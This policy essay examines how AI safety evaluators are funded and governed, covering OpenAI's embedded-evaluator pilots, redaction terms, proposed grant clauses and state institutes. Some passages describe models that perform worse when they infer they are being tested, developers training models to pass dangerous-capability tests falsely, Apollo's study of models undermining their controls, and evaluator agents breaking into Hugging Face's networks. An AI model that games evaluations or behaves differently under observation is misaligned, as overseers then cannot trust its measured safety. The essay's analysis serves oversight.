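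Apollo's pilot is longer. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the publication terms in his newsletter, thezvi. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions limit its conclusions.

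Apollo also accepted an attestation rule, under which it can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule is defensible, since employees can be wrong about work they don't do themselves. But it is most restrictive when a fact is embarrassing and only the company's staff know it. Apollo is allowed to report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which gives the company a reason not to refuse too often.

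OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. A worried employee therefore can't discuss concerns with the evaluators privately.

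The other two agreements are narrower or more practical. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that this is less than METR had proposed. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

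Most of the critics' complaints concern access. In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that a truly independent investigation would give OpenAI less say over what is investigated. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but noted that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

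OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that they have a process for getting statements about what they learn informally.

The dispute continued after the work began. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". An OpenAI employee answered that this part was the complete training run of a frontier model, according to Elbadil's Arabic report *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026). Both statements could be true. The two sides disagreed about what the agreement covered, which a precise written scope might have settled in advance.

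OpenAI added to the distrust in October by dismissing three safety employees who had worked closely with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI's ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. The three say they fear that the company is retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues in his last week why evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements in access. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the dismissals give its remaining staff a reason to say less to evaluators.

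### What evaluators want, and what Anthropic offers

On 18 September 2026, before the agreements, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). On most points, its conditions exceed what OpenAI has agreed to.

| Term | Forum's minimum | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety | For Transluce, intellectual property and other non-public information; for Apollo, confidential information |
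| How long redactions last | A limited time | Transluce's announcement mentions no end date |
| Access | Equal to that of the company's highly privileged employees | Agreed models, records and periods |
| Conversations with staff | Candid and one to one | Apollo may interview approved staff, under the attestation rule |
| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Transluce may take concerns directly to the safety committee |

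The difference over grounds for redaction may be the most important. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so OpenAI's wording for Transluce would let the company ask to remove nearly any useful detail. The Forum's list is narrower, although a determined developer could interpret "intellectual property" very broadly. The letter also doesn't name anyone to decide whether a redaction is justified. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but both are part of the organisation it is evaluating. The signatories include the heads of several evaluators, who would benefit from these conditions, but that doesn't make the conditions unreasonable.

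Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI by giving six METR researchers employee-level access. It compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Broad access doesn't determine what METR may publish, so a public funder would need to ask Anthropic about redactions too.

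### How publication can spoil a test

Editorial control shouldn't oblige an evaluator to publish its test questions. Published questions can end up in the web text that developers use to train the next model, as some benchmark questions already have, and a higher score may then reflect memory instead of ability. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect by writing new questions to match a well-known public set. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new questions. Many leading models showed little sign of the problem, so a leak doesn't always invalidate a test.

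Developers can also train on a test deliberately. If the test measures dangerous capabilities, they may do this to lower the model's score, rather than to raise it as they would on an ordinary benchmark. They could teach a model to refuse the published questions about pathogens while leaving its knowledge intact. The model would then appear safe on the test, even though an attacker could still get the dangerous information by asking differently.

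Publication may also help a model guess what a test is for. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real use. The models did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test, though the test and real cases were only approximately matched. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but 23% of the time when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions. A model's guess about a test's purpose therefore seems to affect its performance a good deal, and a model that has read about the test in its training data can probably guess better.

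Even an unpublished test can leak, because an evaluator of a closed model usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers. OpenAI has offered some evaluators zero data retention, meaning it keeps no record of their queries. Keeping questions secret also prevents readers from checking whether they were fair. An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing a few examples and all retired tasks, and by letting a state institute inspect the live ones. It can also compare a model's scores on public and private tasks of similar difficulty, since a large gap suggests a leak.

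### Clauses for a public grant

A grant agreement binds the evaluator but not the developer. If the test depends on the developer's cooperation, the funder should not pay until the developer has signed matching terms. This isn't necessary for an open-weight model. The periods below are rough judgements informed by software practice. A funder should shorten them if others prove quick to rediscover these findings.

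1. The evaluator tells the developer and a named contact at the state institute within three working days of confirming a dangerous capability. The institute warns other developers whose models may have it, and the defenders who most need to prepare.
2. The developer has 14 days after receiving the draft report to ask for redactions. Each request identifies a passage, gives a reason and proposes an end date. The only valid reasons are public safety, security, personal privacy, customers' data and trade secrets. The institute may make requests on the same terms. (OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports. The next clause gives it that time, with a limit.)
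3. The evaluator publishes its report 90 days after notifying the developer. A panel may bring the date forward if attackers are already using the capability, or allow one extension of 30 days if a defence is nearly ready.
4. The same panel decides any disputed redaction within ten working days. It consists of a technical expert from the institute, a security specialist, and someone from outside government whom both the evaluator and the developer accept. The evaluator and the developer may argue their case but have no vote. Neither does the official who manages the grant, because funders can dislike findings too.
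5. Every redaction expires after a year unless the panel renews it. The panel may keep renewing protection for a method that would still help someone make a weapon.
6. The developer lets the evaluator test any fix in the version that it intends to release. The report states whether the evaluator could confirm that the fix works. Hashim describes what happens without such a clause: UK AISI was unable to verify OpenAI's final repair of a safeguard in GPT-5.5, and the public had to take the company's word for it.
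7. The evaluator may keep live test tasks private, but deposits a copy with the institute and publishes tasks when it retires them.
8. The funder pays the agreed sum whether or not the search finds anything, and however much of the finding the panel withholds.
9. The evaluator always publishes who paid and how much, which developer's system it tested and when, what access it requested and received, and whether it reached a conclusion. It also gives the number of redactions, the reason for each, and whether they would change a reader's view of the result. The panel may withhold the name of a capability if the name alone would help an attacker, but it can't withhold this statement. Every grant produces one on the same schedule, including grants for searches that find nothing, so an attacker learns nothing from the mere fact that a statement has appeared.

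## Funding evaluators directly: state institutes, contracts and grants

Good disclosure terms achieve nothing unless somebody looks for dangerous capabilities, and the most direct way for the state to ensure this is to pay for the search. It can employ evaluators in a government institute, hire them on contract, or give them grants and let them decide how to search.

The argument for public funding is that searching for dangerous capabilities is the underpaid part of evaluators' work. An official can help an evaluator get access to a model at no cost, but a researcher who spends four months on elicitation still needs a salary. Public money can also fund research into questions that no developer would choose to ask. The disadvantage is that ministers gain the influence over evaluators that developers or donors had before.

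### A public buyer of discoveries

Research on software security includes a formal comparison of ways to pay for discovery. For years CERT/CC relied on unpaid reports of flaws and warned everyone about them. In the early 2000s firms such as iDefense began paying researchers for flaws and selling the warnings to subscribers. Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, modelled whether this new market left software users better off.

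In their model, a well-meaning researcher and a hacker both look for a single flaw. Each has a chance γ of coming across it without trying, and can add to that chance by making an effort, α for the researcher and β for the hacker. The cost rises with the square of the effort. The chance that the researcher gets there first is

(α + γ) × (1 − (β + γ)/2)

The first part is the researcher's chance of finding the flaw at all, and the second is the average chance that the hacker hasn't already found it. A higher reward reduces attacks in two ways. The researcher works harder, which makes the hacker less likely to find the flaw first. The hacker then has less to gain from looking, so he makes less effort.

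In Kannan and Telang's model, users differ in how much they would lose in an attack. A private firm with no competitors sets the subscription price that maximizes its profit, and at that price the subscribers are always just the third of users with the most to lose. The firm can also leak the flaw once it has protected its subscribers. Hackers then attack everyone else, which makes a subscription more valuable. Kannan and Telang found no law at the time that made a firm liable for such a leak.

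The table shows the model's results for the values behind two of their graphs, assuming nobody finds the flaw by luck (γ = 0). The units are arbitrary. Users' losses include subscriptions, but the total counts the reward instead of subscriptions, because subscriptions only move money from users to the firm.

| Arrangement | Reward for a flaw | Who gets the warning | Loss to users | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
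| Passive public body | None | Everyone | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Private buyer that leaks | 7.9 | One third of users | 19.0 | 15.7 |
| Private buyer that may not leak | 1.7 | One third of users | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| Publicly funded buyer | 6.4 | Everyone | 8.4 | 10.8 |

If no one finds flaws by luck, the passive body receives no reports and has no effect. The private buyer that leaks is worse than having no body at all. Banning leaks makes the private market slightly better than nothing, but its advantage over the passive body disappears once the researcher and the hacker each have about a 12% chance of finding the flaw without effort. Above that, enough people report flaws for free that users do better with the passive body, which passes every report to everyone.

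The public buyer's advantage is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kannan and Telang assume that the buyer sets the reward and the subscription price to minimize total loss. It could copy the prices of an honest private firm if those were best, so it can't do worse than one. Demsetz's criticism of Arrow applies fully here, because the model leaves out ministers who dislike bad news and agencies that want to keep the flaw for their own use. It also leaves out the cost of setting up the public body, and nobody has tested the model on data.

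The result about leaks is more informative because it doesn't obviously follow from the assumptions. Commercial AI evaluators mostly sell tests to developers and to companies choosing a model, and there is no evidence that any of them leaks findings to frighten customers. But an evaluator that sold banks early warnings of dangerous capabilities would profit from the fear of everyone who hadn't subscribed. Officials should settle such a business's disclosure duties before helping it grow.

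The effect on hackers applies only partly to AI. In the model, a warning ends the hacker's opportunity because every user who receives it is immediately safe. This is roughly true of a dangerous capability in a closed AI model if the developer restricts access, but not of one in an open-weight model.

### Who should do the work

Once the state has decided to pay, it has to choose whom to pay. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, set out four ways to get a new evaluation developed:

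- A state institute develops it alone. This gives the most security, independence from developers and access to classified information, but it is expensive and does nothing for outside evaluators.
- A state institute develops it together with experts on contract. The institute gains rare skills and can still use secret material, at the price of some time spent on coordination.
- Outside evaluators develop it with a grant from the state, a foundation or a developer. They can experiment and repeat one another's work, but the funder sees less of what they are doing.
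- The AI developer does it, voluntarily or because the law says so. The developer has the expertise and the model, and an obvious interest in a flattering result.

The memo then gives criteria for choosing among them. The body lists eight, four about the risk and four about the method, although the abstract refers to nine. The table applies these criteria to one of the memo's examples, a test of whether a model helps novices work towards a biological weapon by giving them unclassified information. The method is a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model.

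| Criterion | What the official has to establish | The uplift study |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | How rare the necessary knowledge is | Very few people have experience of biosecurity evaluation |
| Sensitive information | Whether developers of the test need security clearance | Probably not |
| Urgency | Whether serious harm could come before a good test exists | A judgement for the official |
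| Incentive to prevent the harm | Whether whoever builds the test wants the truth | Outsiders would suffer most of the harm, so a developer's own interest is too weak |
| Access to the model | Whether ordinary use is enough | It is, unless the developer will release the weights |
| Cost | Who can afford to develop the test | Fairly low, according to the memo |
| Expertise in the method | How much technical skill the test needs | Little, beyond knowledge of the subject |
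| Ease of checking | Whether a public body could tell if the test was bad | Moderately easy, since some standards exist |

The official first rules out candidates who couldn't do the job. Here a state institute, a university, a specialist non-profit and an AI developer with biologists on its staff could all remain, because the work doesn't require secrets or unusual access. The official then picks the most suitable of those left, considering who would produce a working test soonest and who is independent enough, given how much harm is at stake. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, the official has to judge whether a public body would notice a faulty test, and how long that would take.

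Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that the state should fund several outside groups to develop tests of this kind, and perhaps also require developers to produce some that others can check. They recommend the same for cyber tests that need only ordinary access to a model. They would keep work on a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon inside government, because it could require classified information and deep access to the model.

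This sorting is useful mainly because it makes an official look at one test at a time, but it handles cost poorly. The memo calls an uplift study fairly cheap because it doesn't need long rounds of technical adjustment. That may be true of designing the study, but running a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' is hardly cheap. An official who applied the criteria only to the design could fund a protocol that nobody can afford to carry out. It would be better to sort the design and the trial separately, and a university might easily win the design work but not the trial.

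Staff of Apollo Research and of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, helped write the memo, and both organisations could receive such grants. An employee of UK AISI also helped write it. The official should know about these affiliations, but they don't make the writers' preference for outside grants suspicious, since the writers also assign some work to the state.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares who runs the tests and judges the results in nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. The regimes cover areas such as the airworthiness of new aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the work where the information was sensitive, the company's claims were expensive to check, the risk was poorly understood, outsiders would suffer if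 something went wrong, and a few companies dominated the industry. Aviation regulators, for example, help write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks the auditors.

Frontier AI has all of these features, at least for some tests. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to be directly involved in tests that require partial or full access to a model's inner workings. Under public supervision, private firms could run tests that only involve questioning a model and reading its answers, and could audit a company's security and management. This would limit how many people see the most sensitive material and leave the more routine work to firms that can do it faster.

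Stein and colleagues show how governments have divided the work in nine regimes, but they say they did not measure how effective those regimes were. In 2026, however, access has gone to private organisations, with METR researchers working inside Anthropic and Apollo staff inside OpenAI. A government that wanted to follow Stein and colleagues' advice would have to persuade developers to admit civil servants too, or pass a law requiring it.

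Stein and colleagues think that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union could need hundreds of employees for AI auditing, as nuclear safety and the life sciences do. They think the number should grow with the risk, the size of the industry and its concentration. They call this a first, rough estimate, but it offers some way to judge existing budgets.

### The British institute

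UK AISI is the best-funded state-run evaluator. It has a budget of £66m a year and says it employs more than 100 technical staff. Most of its evaluators could earn more at the companies whose models they test, so salaries probably take up a large share of the budget, leaving less for computing.

The institute can access a model before release only if the developer consents, because no British law requires developers to hand models over. This voluntary access has so far led to serious work, including the report on Mythos Preview. But it can run out at a bad time, as it did with OpenAI's final fix to GPT-5.5.

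AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for building and running evaluations, which saves other evaluators from writing the same code. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that other institutes offer similar tools. This is a cheap way to support the field because it reduces the work involved in later searches for dangerous capabilities, including searches that AISI never hears about.

AISI's grants to outsiders are smaller, and most pay for work on remedies rather than the discovery of dangerous capabilities. The Challenge Fund, which AISI opened in 2025, offered £5m in grants of up to £200,000 for work on safeguards, keeping AI systems under control, and related problems. A £200,000 grant might employ two researchers for a year, but it would not pay for a simulated corporate network or a large laboratory trial. AISI does help fund METR, but Britain has mostly kept the search for dangerous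 capabilities inside government.

That division is reasonable where the search requires secret information. It fits the Oxford criteria less well for ordinary cyber tests, which outsiders can develop. Giving outsiders more of this work would provide a second opinion. AISI has admitted errors in its own evaluations, and an evaluator with different tests and staff is more likely to catch the next error than AISI is.

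AISI is part of a government department and has no founding statute, so a minister could change its work or stop its publications without asking Parliament. No minister has done so, but the American centre shows how quickly such changes can happen.

### The American centre

CAISI does much the same job as AISI, its British counterpart. But its budget of $10m a year is about one eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Assuming an evaluator costs $250,000 a year with overheads, which is probably low, $10m would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

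Congress has considered paying more. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20m a year from 2027 to 2032, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed raising it to $100m, but withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. On the same assumption about salaries, $20m would employ 80 people and $100m would employ 400, so only the larger sum would pay for the hundreds of staff that Stein and colleagues had in mind. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to vote the money each year.

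The centre has also lost two directors this year. In April, the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he became director. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of the centre's parent institute has since also served as its acting director.

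In June the centre stopped publishing its assessments of AI models. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had ordered the halt while the government put a new executive order into effect. The White House said publicly only that many agencies were working together on the president's AI agenda. The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the new testing arrangements. Congress began to ask questions that month, and the centre was still not publishing in November. Putting the order into effect is therefore a weaker explanation for the halt than it was in June, unless the work is running very late.

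Control has also been moving towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which summarises a report by The Information, describes a plan in October to transfer three senior CAISSI officials, who would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

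The case for the move is that evaluators close to a president can warn him quickly, and that coordination between departments is difficult. Some people also told the Associated Press that closeness could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. There is little evidence for this so far. The visible attempts to raise its budget came from members of Congress and OpenAI, and began before the October plan. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings to suit the industry. There is no public example of that either, but one would be unlikely to emerge from an agency that doesn't publish its findings.

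Companies rarely lobby for a better-funded inspector, as OpenAI has done. The company may value a competent government tester whose findings reassure customers. It may also prefer a small civilian office that it knows to a security agency that could delay its products. Both motives are compatible with the centre doing good work, so OpenAI's support is little evidence of the work's quality.

### Testing in secret

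The centre had been waiting for Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order directs the Treasury, the Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licensing.

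Secrecy keeps the test away from attackers and out of training data. Few evaluators can match the NSA staff's knowledge of how real intrusions work.

But the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can then catch its mistakes. A classified benchmark that underestimates models could stay wrong for a long time, because the evaluators who might spot the error can't see the benchmark. The NSA also hacks foreign computers, so it has its own reasons to keep a capability secret.

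The Federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (which houses CERT/CC) and a centre run by MITRE. They already have secure buildings, cleared staff and contracts with the relevant agencies. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision.

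This protects well against technical error but poorly against political pressure. The laboratories are independent of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Pentagon, to which the NSA belongs, pays for much of their work. An assessor in that position will probably report a badly designed test, but it may be slower to report that its largest customer doesn't want the result made public. The grant clauses about publication therefore matter more for a government laboratory than for a non-profit with several donors.

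The order also barely specifies who will pay for this work. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking will get. The order creates a clearing house to find and confirm software flaws and get them patched, which seems similar to Kannan and Telang's publicly funded buyer. But the Treasury, which leads the clearing house, did not specifically request money for it in 2027. On grants, the order only tells budget officials to find out whether existing programmes have spare funds for people who develop AI tools that detect flaws. A public buyer without money is the passive body in Kannan and Telang's model, which depends on people's willingness to help without pay.

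### Contracts and partnerships

A contract suits a government that knows what it wants to find out. The funder names the model, the capability and the method, and can reject poor work. A grant leaves more of these choices to the evaluator, which is better when the official doesn't yet know where the danger lies. With a contract, somebody in government has to understand the subject well enough to write the specification. Stein and colleagues advise institutes to build that skill by carrying out audits themselves. An institute that contracts out everything will eventually lose the ability to tell good work from bad.

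The European AI Office has relied heavily on contracts. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9m of technical help over three years, divided into six lots that included chemical and biological risks, cyberattack, and loss of control over AI systems. That averages about €500,000 a year for each lot, which is enough to design tests and advise officials but not to run many expensive tests. The Office has a legal advantage over AISI, since the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Its evaluators may therefore be able to do more with a modest contract, because they don't have to negotiate for access.

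The American centre has tried a partnership that may have cost it very little. In autumn 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The questions cover procedures that could be used for good or harm, such as making a certain molecule. Chemists wrote and reviewed the questions, and Scale tested about 30 models on them. The models answered roughly half correctly, and the best reached about 67%. They often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

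A good score on written questions doesn't show that a novice could make anything in a laboratory. DualChem is better used as a quick check that a government can repeat on every new model, as long as the questions stay private.

FedScoop does not say who paid. The arrangement is a joint research agreement called a CRADA, under which American law allows a federal laboratory to contribute staff, equipment and facilities but not to give its partner money. Scale therefore presumably paid for its own share, including the experts, unless a separate contract covered its costs. CAISI chose the subject and supplied knowledge of the risk.

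Scale had commercial reasons to do this. It sells testing to governments, and its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any field they cared about. DualChem is a useful public good, but it is also a sample of what Scale sells. It is therefore weak evidence that evaluators will search without payment, since a company would be unlikely to offer the same terms repeatedly, or to a government that would never become a customer. Scale's independence also needs checking, because developers buy its training data and Meta, whose models such a benchmark would test, bought nearly half of the company in 2025.

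The partnership had an unplanned benefit. The centre was ordered to stop publishing its own assessments, but DualChem still came out through Scale. A government that funds outside evaluators and gives them a contractual right to publish will find it harder to stop findings from being published than one that does all the work in a single office.

### When one payer stops

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known software flaw a standard number, so that a software company in Seoul and a hospital in Leeds can be sure they mean the same one. Security teams worldwide use it for free. MITRE runs the list, and the American government pays for it through CISA.

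On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract would run out the next day, although there had been no scandal and nobody had suggested that the list was useless. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment, and the list never went offline. Some members of the list's board announced a foundation to seek other funding, and the following month the European Union's cybersecurity agency opened a database it had already been planning.

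The scare did little lasting damage, so it is poor evidence that public funding fails. It does show how the spillover problem recurs among states and leaves a single payer. While Washington paid for the list, other governments had no reason to contribute, even though their hospitals and banks used it every day.

Such a scare would also do more damage to an evaluator than to a list, which can sit untouched for a fortnight and still be useful. A team of 20 researchers with standing offers from AI companies may start to leave as soon as the payday after next is in doubt, and the next grant won't bring them back. Thurnherr and colleagues worry about state institutes becoming a "single point of failure" as public budgets shrink, so they want a variety of funders. They suggest that direct support, such as quick grants for particular projects, may be needed mainly for the next two to four years,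 after which governments could concentrate on supervising a private market. That timetable looks optimistic for null results and repeated laboratory trials, which will still have few private buyers in four years.

An official can reduce the danger fairly cheaply. Grants can run for three years and require the funder to give 12 months' notice before ending them early. The evaluator can keep enough money from other sources to pay its core staff for six months. A second institute, preferably in another country, can hold copies of the tests and the records needed to run them, which would also have helped when CAISSI stopped publishing. Governments that use the findings can share the cost. Britain has a better reason than most to ask them to contribute, because it spends far more on its institute than the United States does, mostly to test American models.

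## Convening, licensing or charging developers instead

Evaluators have some problems that grants can't solve. METR has been promised more money than it asked for and still struggles to find staff, and no grant can oblige a developer to open its internal systems. The state can help with such problems by convening, which means supporting evaluators without paying them, for instance by arranging access to those systems. This costs little, and an evaluator that takes no public money can't lose a grant for annoying a minister.

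In an essay from autumn 2026, Leicht argues that the American government should start this way, because it can't keep up with the AI companies and is unlikely to pass a law soon. Outside evaluators already have the expertise and know the developers' staff. They can also work for whichever department ends up running AI policy, whereas experts hired by another department might sit idle. Leicht would have the White House tell developers to let evaluators in, then sign formal understandings with the evaluators, and perhaps contracts later. Official recognition would also help evaluators recruit, by showing researchers that they can have influence outside a big AI company. Leicht acknowledges that the plan relies on companies' fear of the White House, with no law behind it. A president could therefore end the evaluators' access as easily as it was arranged.

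### What the state can do without paying

An evaluator will search without a subsidy only if the chance of a finding, q, multiplied by its private return, R, covers the cost, C. Non-cash help can raise q or R, or lower C a little, but it doesn't pay for anybody's time.

Brokering access to models mainly raises q, the chance that a search produces a finding. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, says that developers whose models could pose systemic risks should give outside evaluators free access (Fortune, 2026). Free access saves some of the computing bill, and a right to it may make evaluators bolder. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators have told her,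 "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." But evaluators would still have to pay salaries. In the invented example, where a search costs £2m and a finding brings the evaluator £3m, access would have to raise the chance of a finding from 20% to about 67% for the search to break even.

Access is especially valuable when a developer and a government disagree. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its model Fable 5 days after release, on national security grounds. Anthropic disputed that the technique in question was dangerous and said that rival models could do the same. It also said it had seen almost none of the government's evidence. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* complains that there was no neutral way to settle the matter. An evaluator whom both sides trusted might have settled the technical part,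 but only with access to Anthropic's model and the government's evidence, which a grant would not have provided.

Legal protection for good-faith testing lowers C by removing a risk to evaluators. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid bypassing a model's safeguards, which elicitation often requires, so an evaluator working without permission can lose its account or face a lawsuit. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. Companies can still sue, however, and asking a model about pathogens may not count as security research. Evaluators who test for nuclear knowledge face another risk because American law treats much information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment it exists, even if a private person produced it.

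A government could protect testers from legal claims by the developer if the testers use their own equipment, leave other people's data alone and report what they find on agreed terms. Bystanders should still be able to sue if an evaluator's agents break into their networks, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, because the threat of a lawsuit is a good reason to build a secure test. Small evaluators and academics, who can't afford lawyers, would gain most. They would still need permission to test an unreleased model.

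Accreditation, in which a public body certifies that an evaluator is competent, can raise R. Arrow's buyer can't judge information before he has it, but a certificate gives him some evidence of the evaluator's competence, which is particularly useful if the evaluator is new. However, certifying evaluators doesn't train them. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, describes a substantial shortage of people with the necessary skills and recommends more investment in training students. Accreditation may therefore still require public spending, on universities. Applying for a certificate also takes time, and brings the evaluator no income until somebody wants to buy a certified test.

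A shared reporting channel covers none of the discoverer's costs. It makes a finding more valuable to society by getting it quickly to people who can act, but the discoverer receives none of that added value. Lawmakers also tend to design these channels for accidents, so a discovery may not qualify. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but only if they happened outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack began inside such a test.

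When state institutes from several countries run the same tests on one model, they can divide the work, which can reduce each country's costs, and they are more likely to notice one another's mistakes. An outside evaluator doesn't share in the savings unless one of the institutes hires it.

Governments can also design tests and leave companies to run them. Scale AI announced an agreement of this kind with an earlier form of the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, covering voluntary pre-release tests in subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers have commercial reasons to test their models in those subjects, so the agreement is weak evidence that they would volunteer for tests that look for dangerous capabilities.

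### Making developers buy verification

A government can create paying customers for evaluators by requiring developers to hire them. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to check AI developers against set criteria. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, makes the case for IVOs. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea. They argue that private bodies have technical knowledge that governments lack. But in their view, only a government can decide which risks the public should accept, hold every company to the same minimum, and revoke a bad verifier's licence. So the government would set the outcomes, and competing IVOs would design and run the tests.

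The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, is a detailed attempt at this. It would cover developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the higher tiers. A developer with revenue above $50m and at least $1bn of AI spending over three years would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and undergo an annual independent audit. One with revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of AI spending would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which could see unredacted records at any time. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

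The table compares the bill with the main state laws and the White House accord, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Duty | Who pays | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Annual audit for large developers, and continuing IVO assessment for very large ones | The developer | First audits due a year after the bill becomes law | Bill in the House, under revision |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit of compliance with safeguards | Presumably the developer | From 2028 | Law |
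| California SB 813 | Standards for IVOs | Developers, through their contracts with evaluators | Signed in September 2026 | Law |
| California AB 1405 | Registry of evaluators | Developers, if they hire from it | Signed in September 2026 | Law |
| White House accord | Internal and external auditors assess safety | Not settled | September 2026 | Voluntary |

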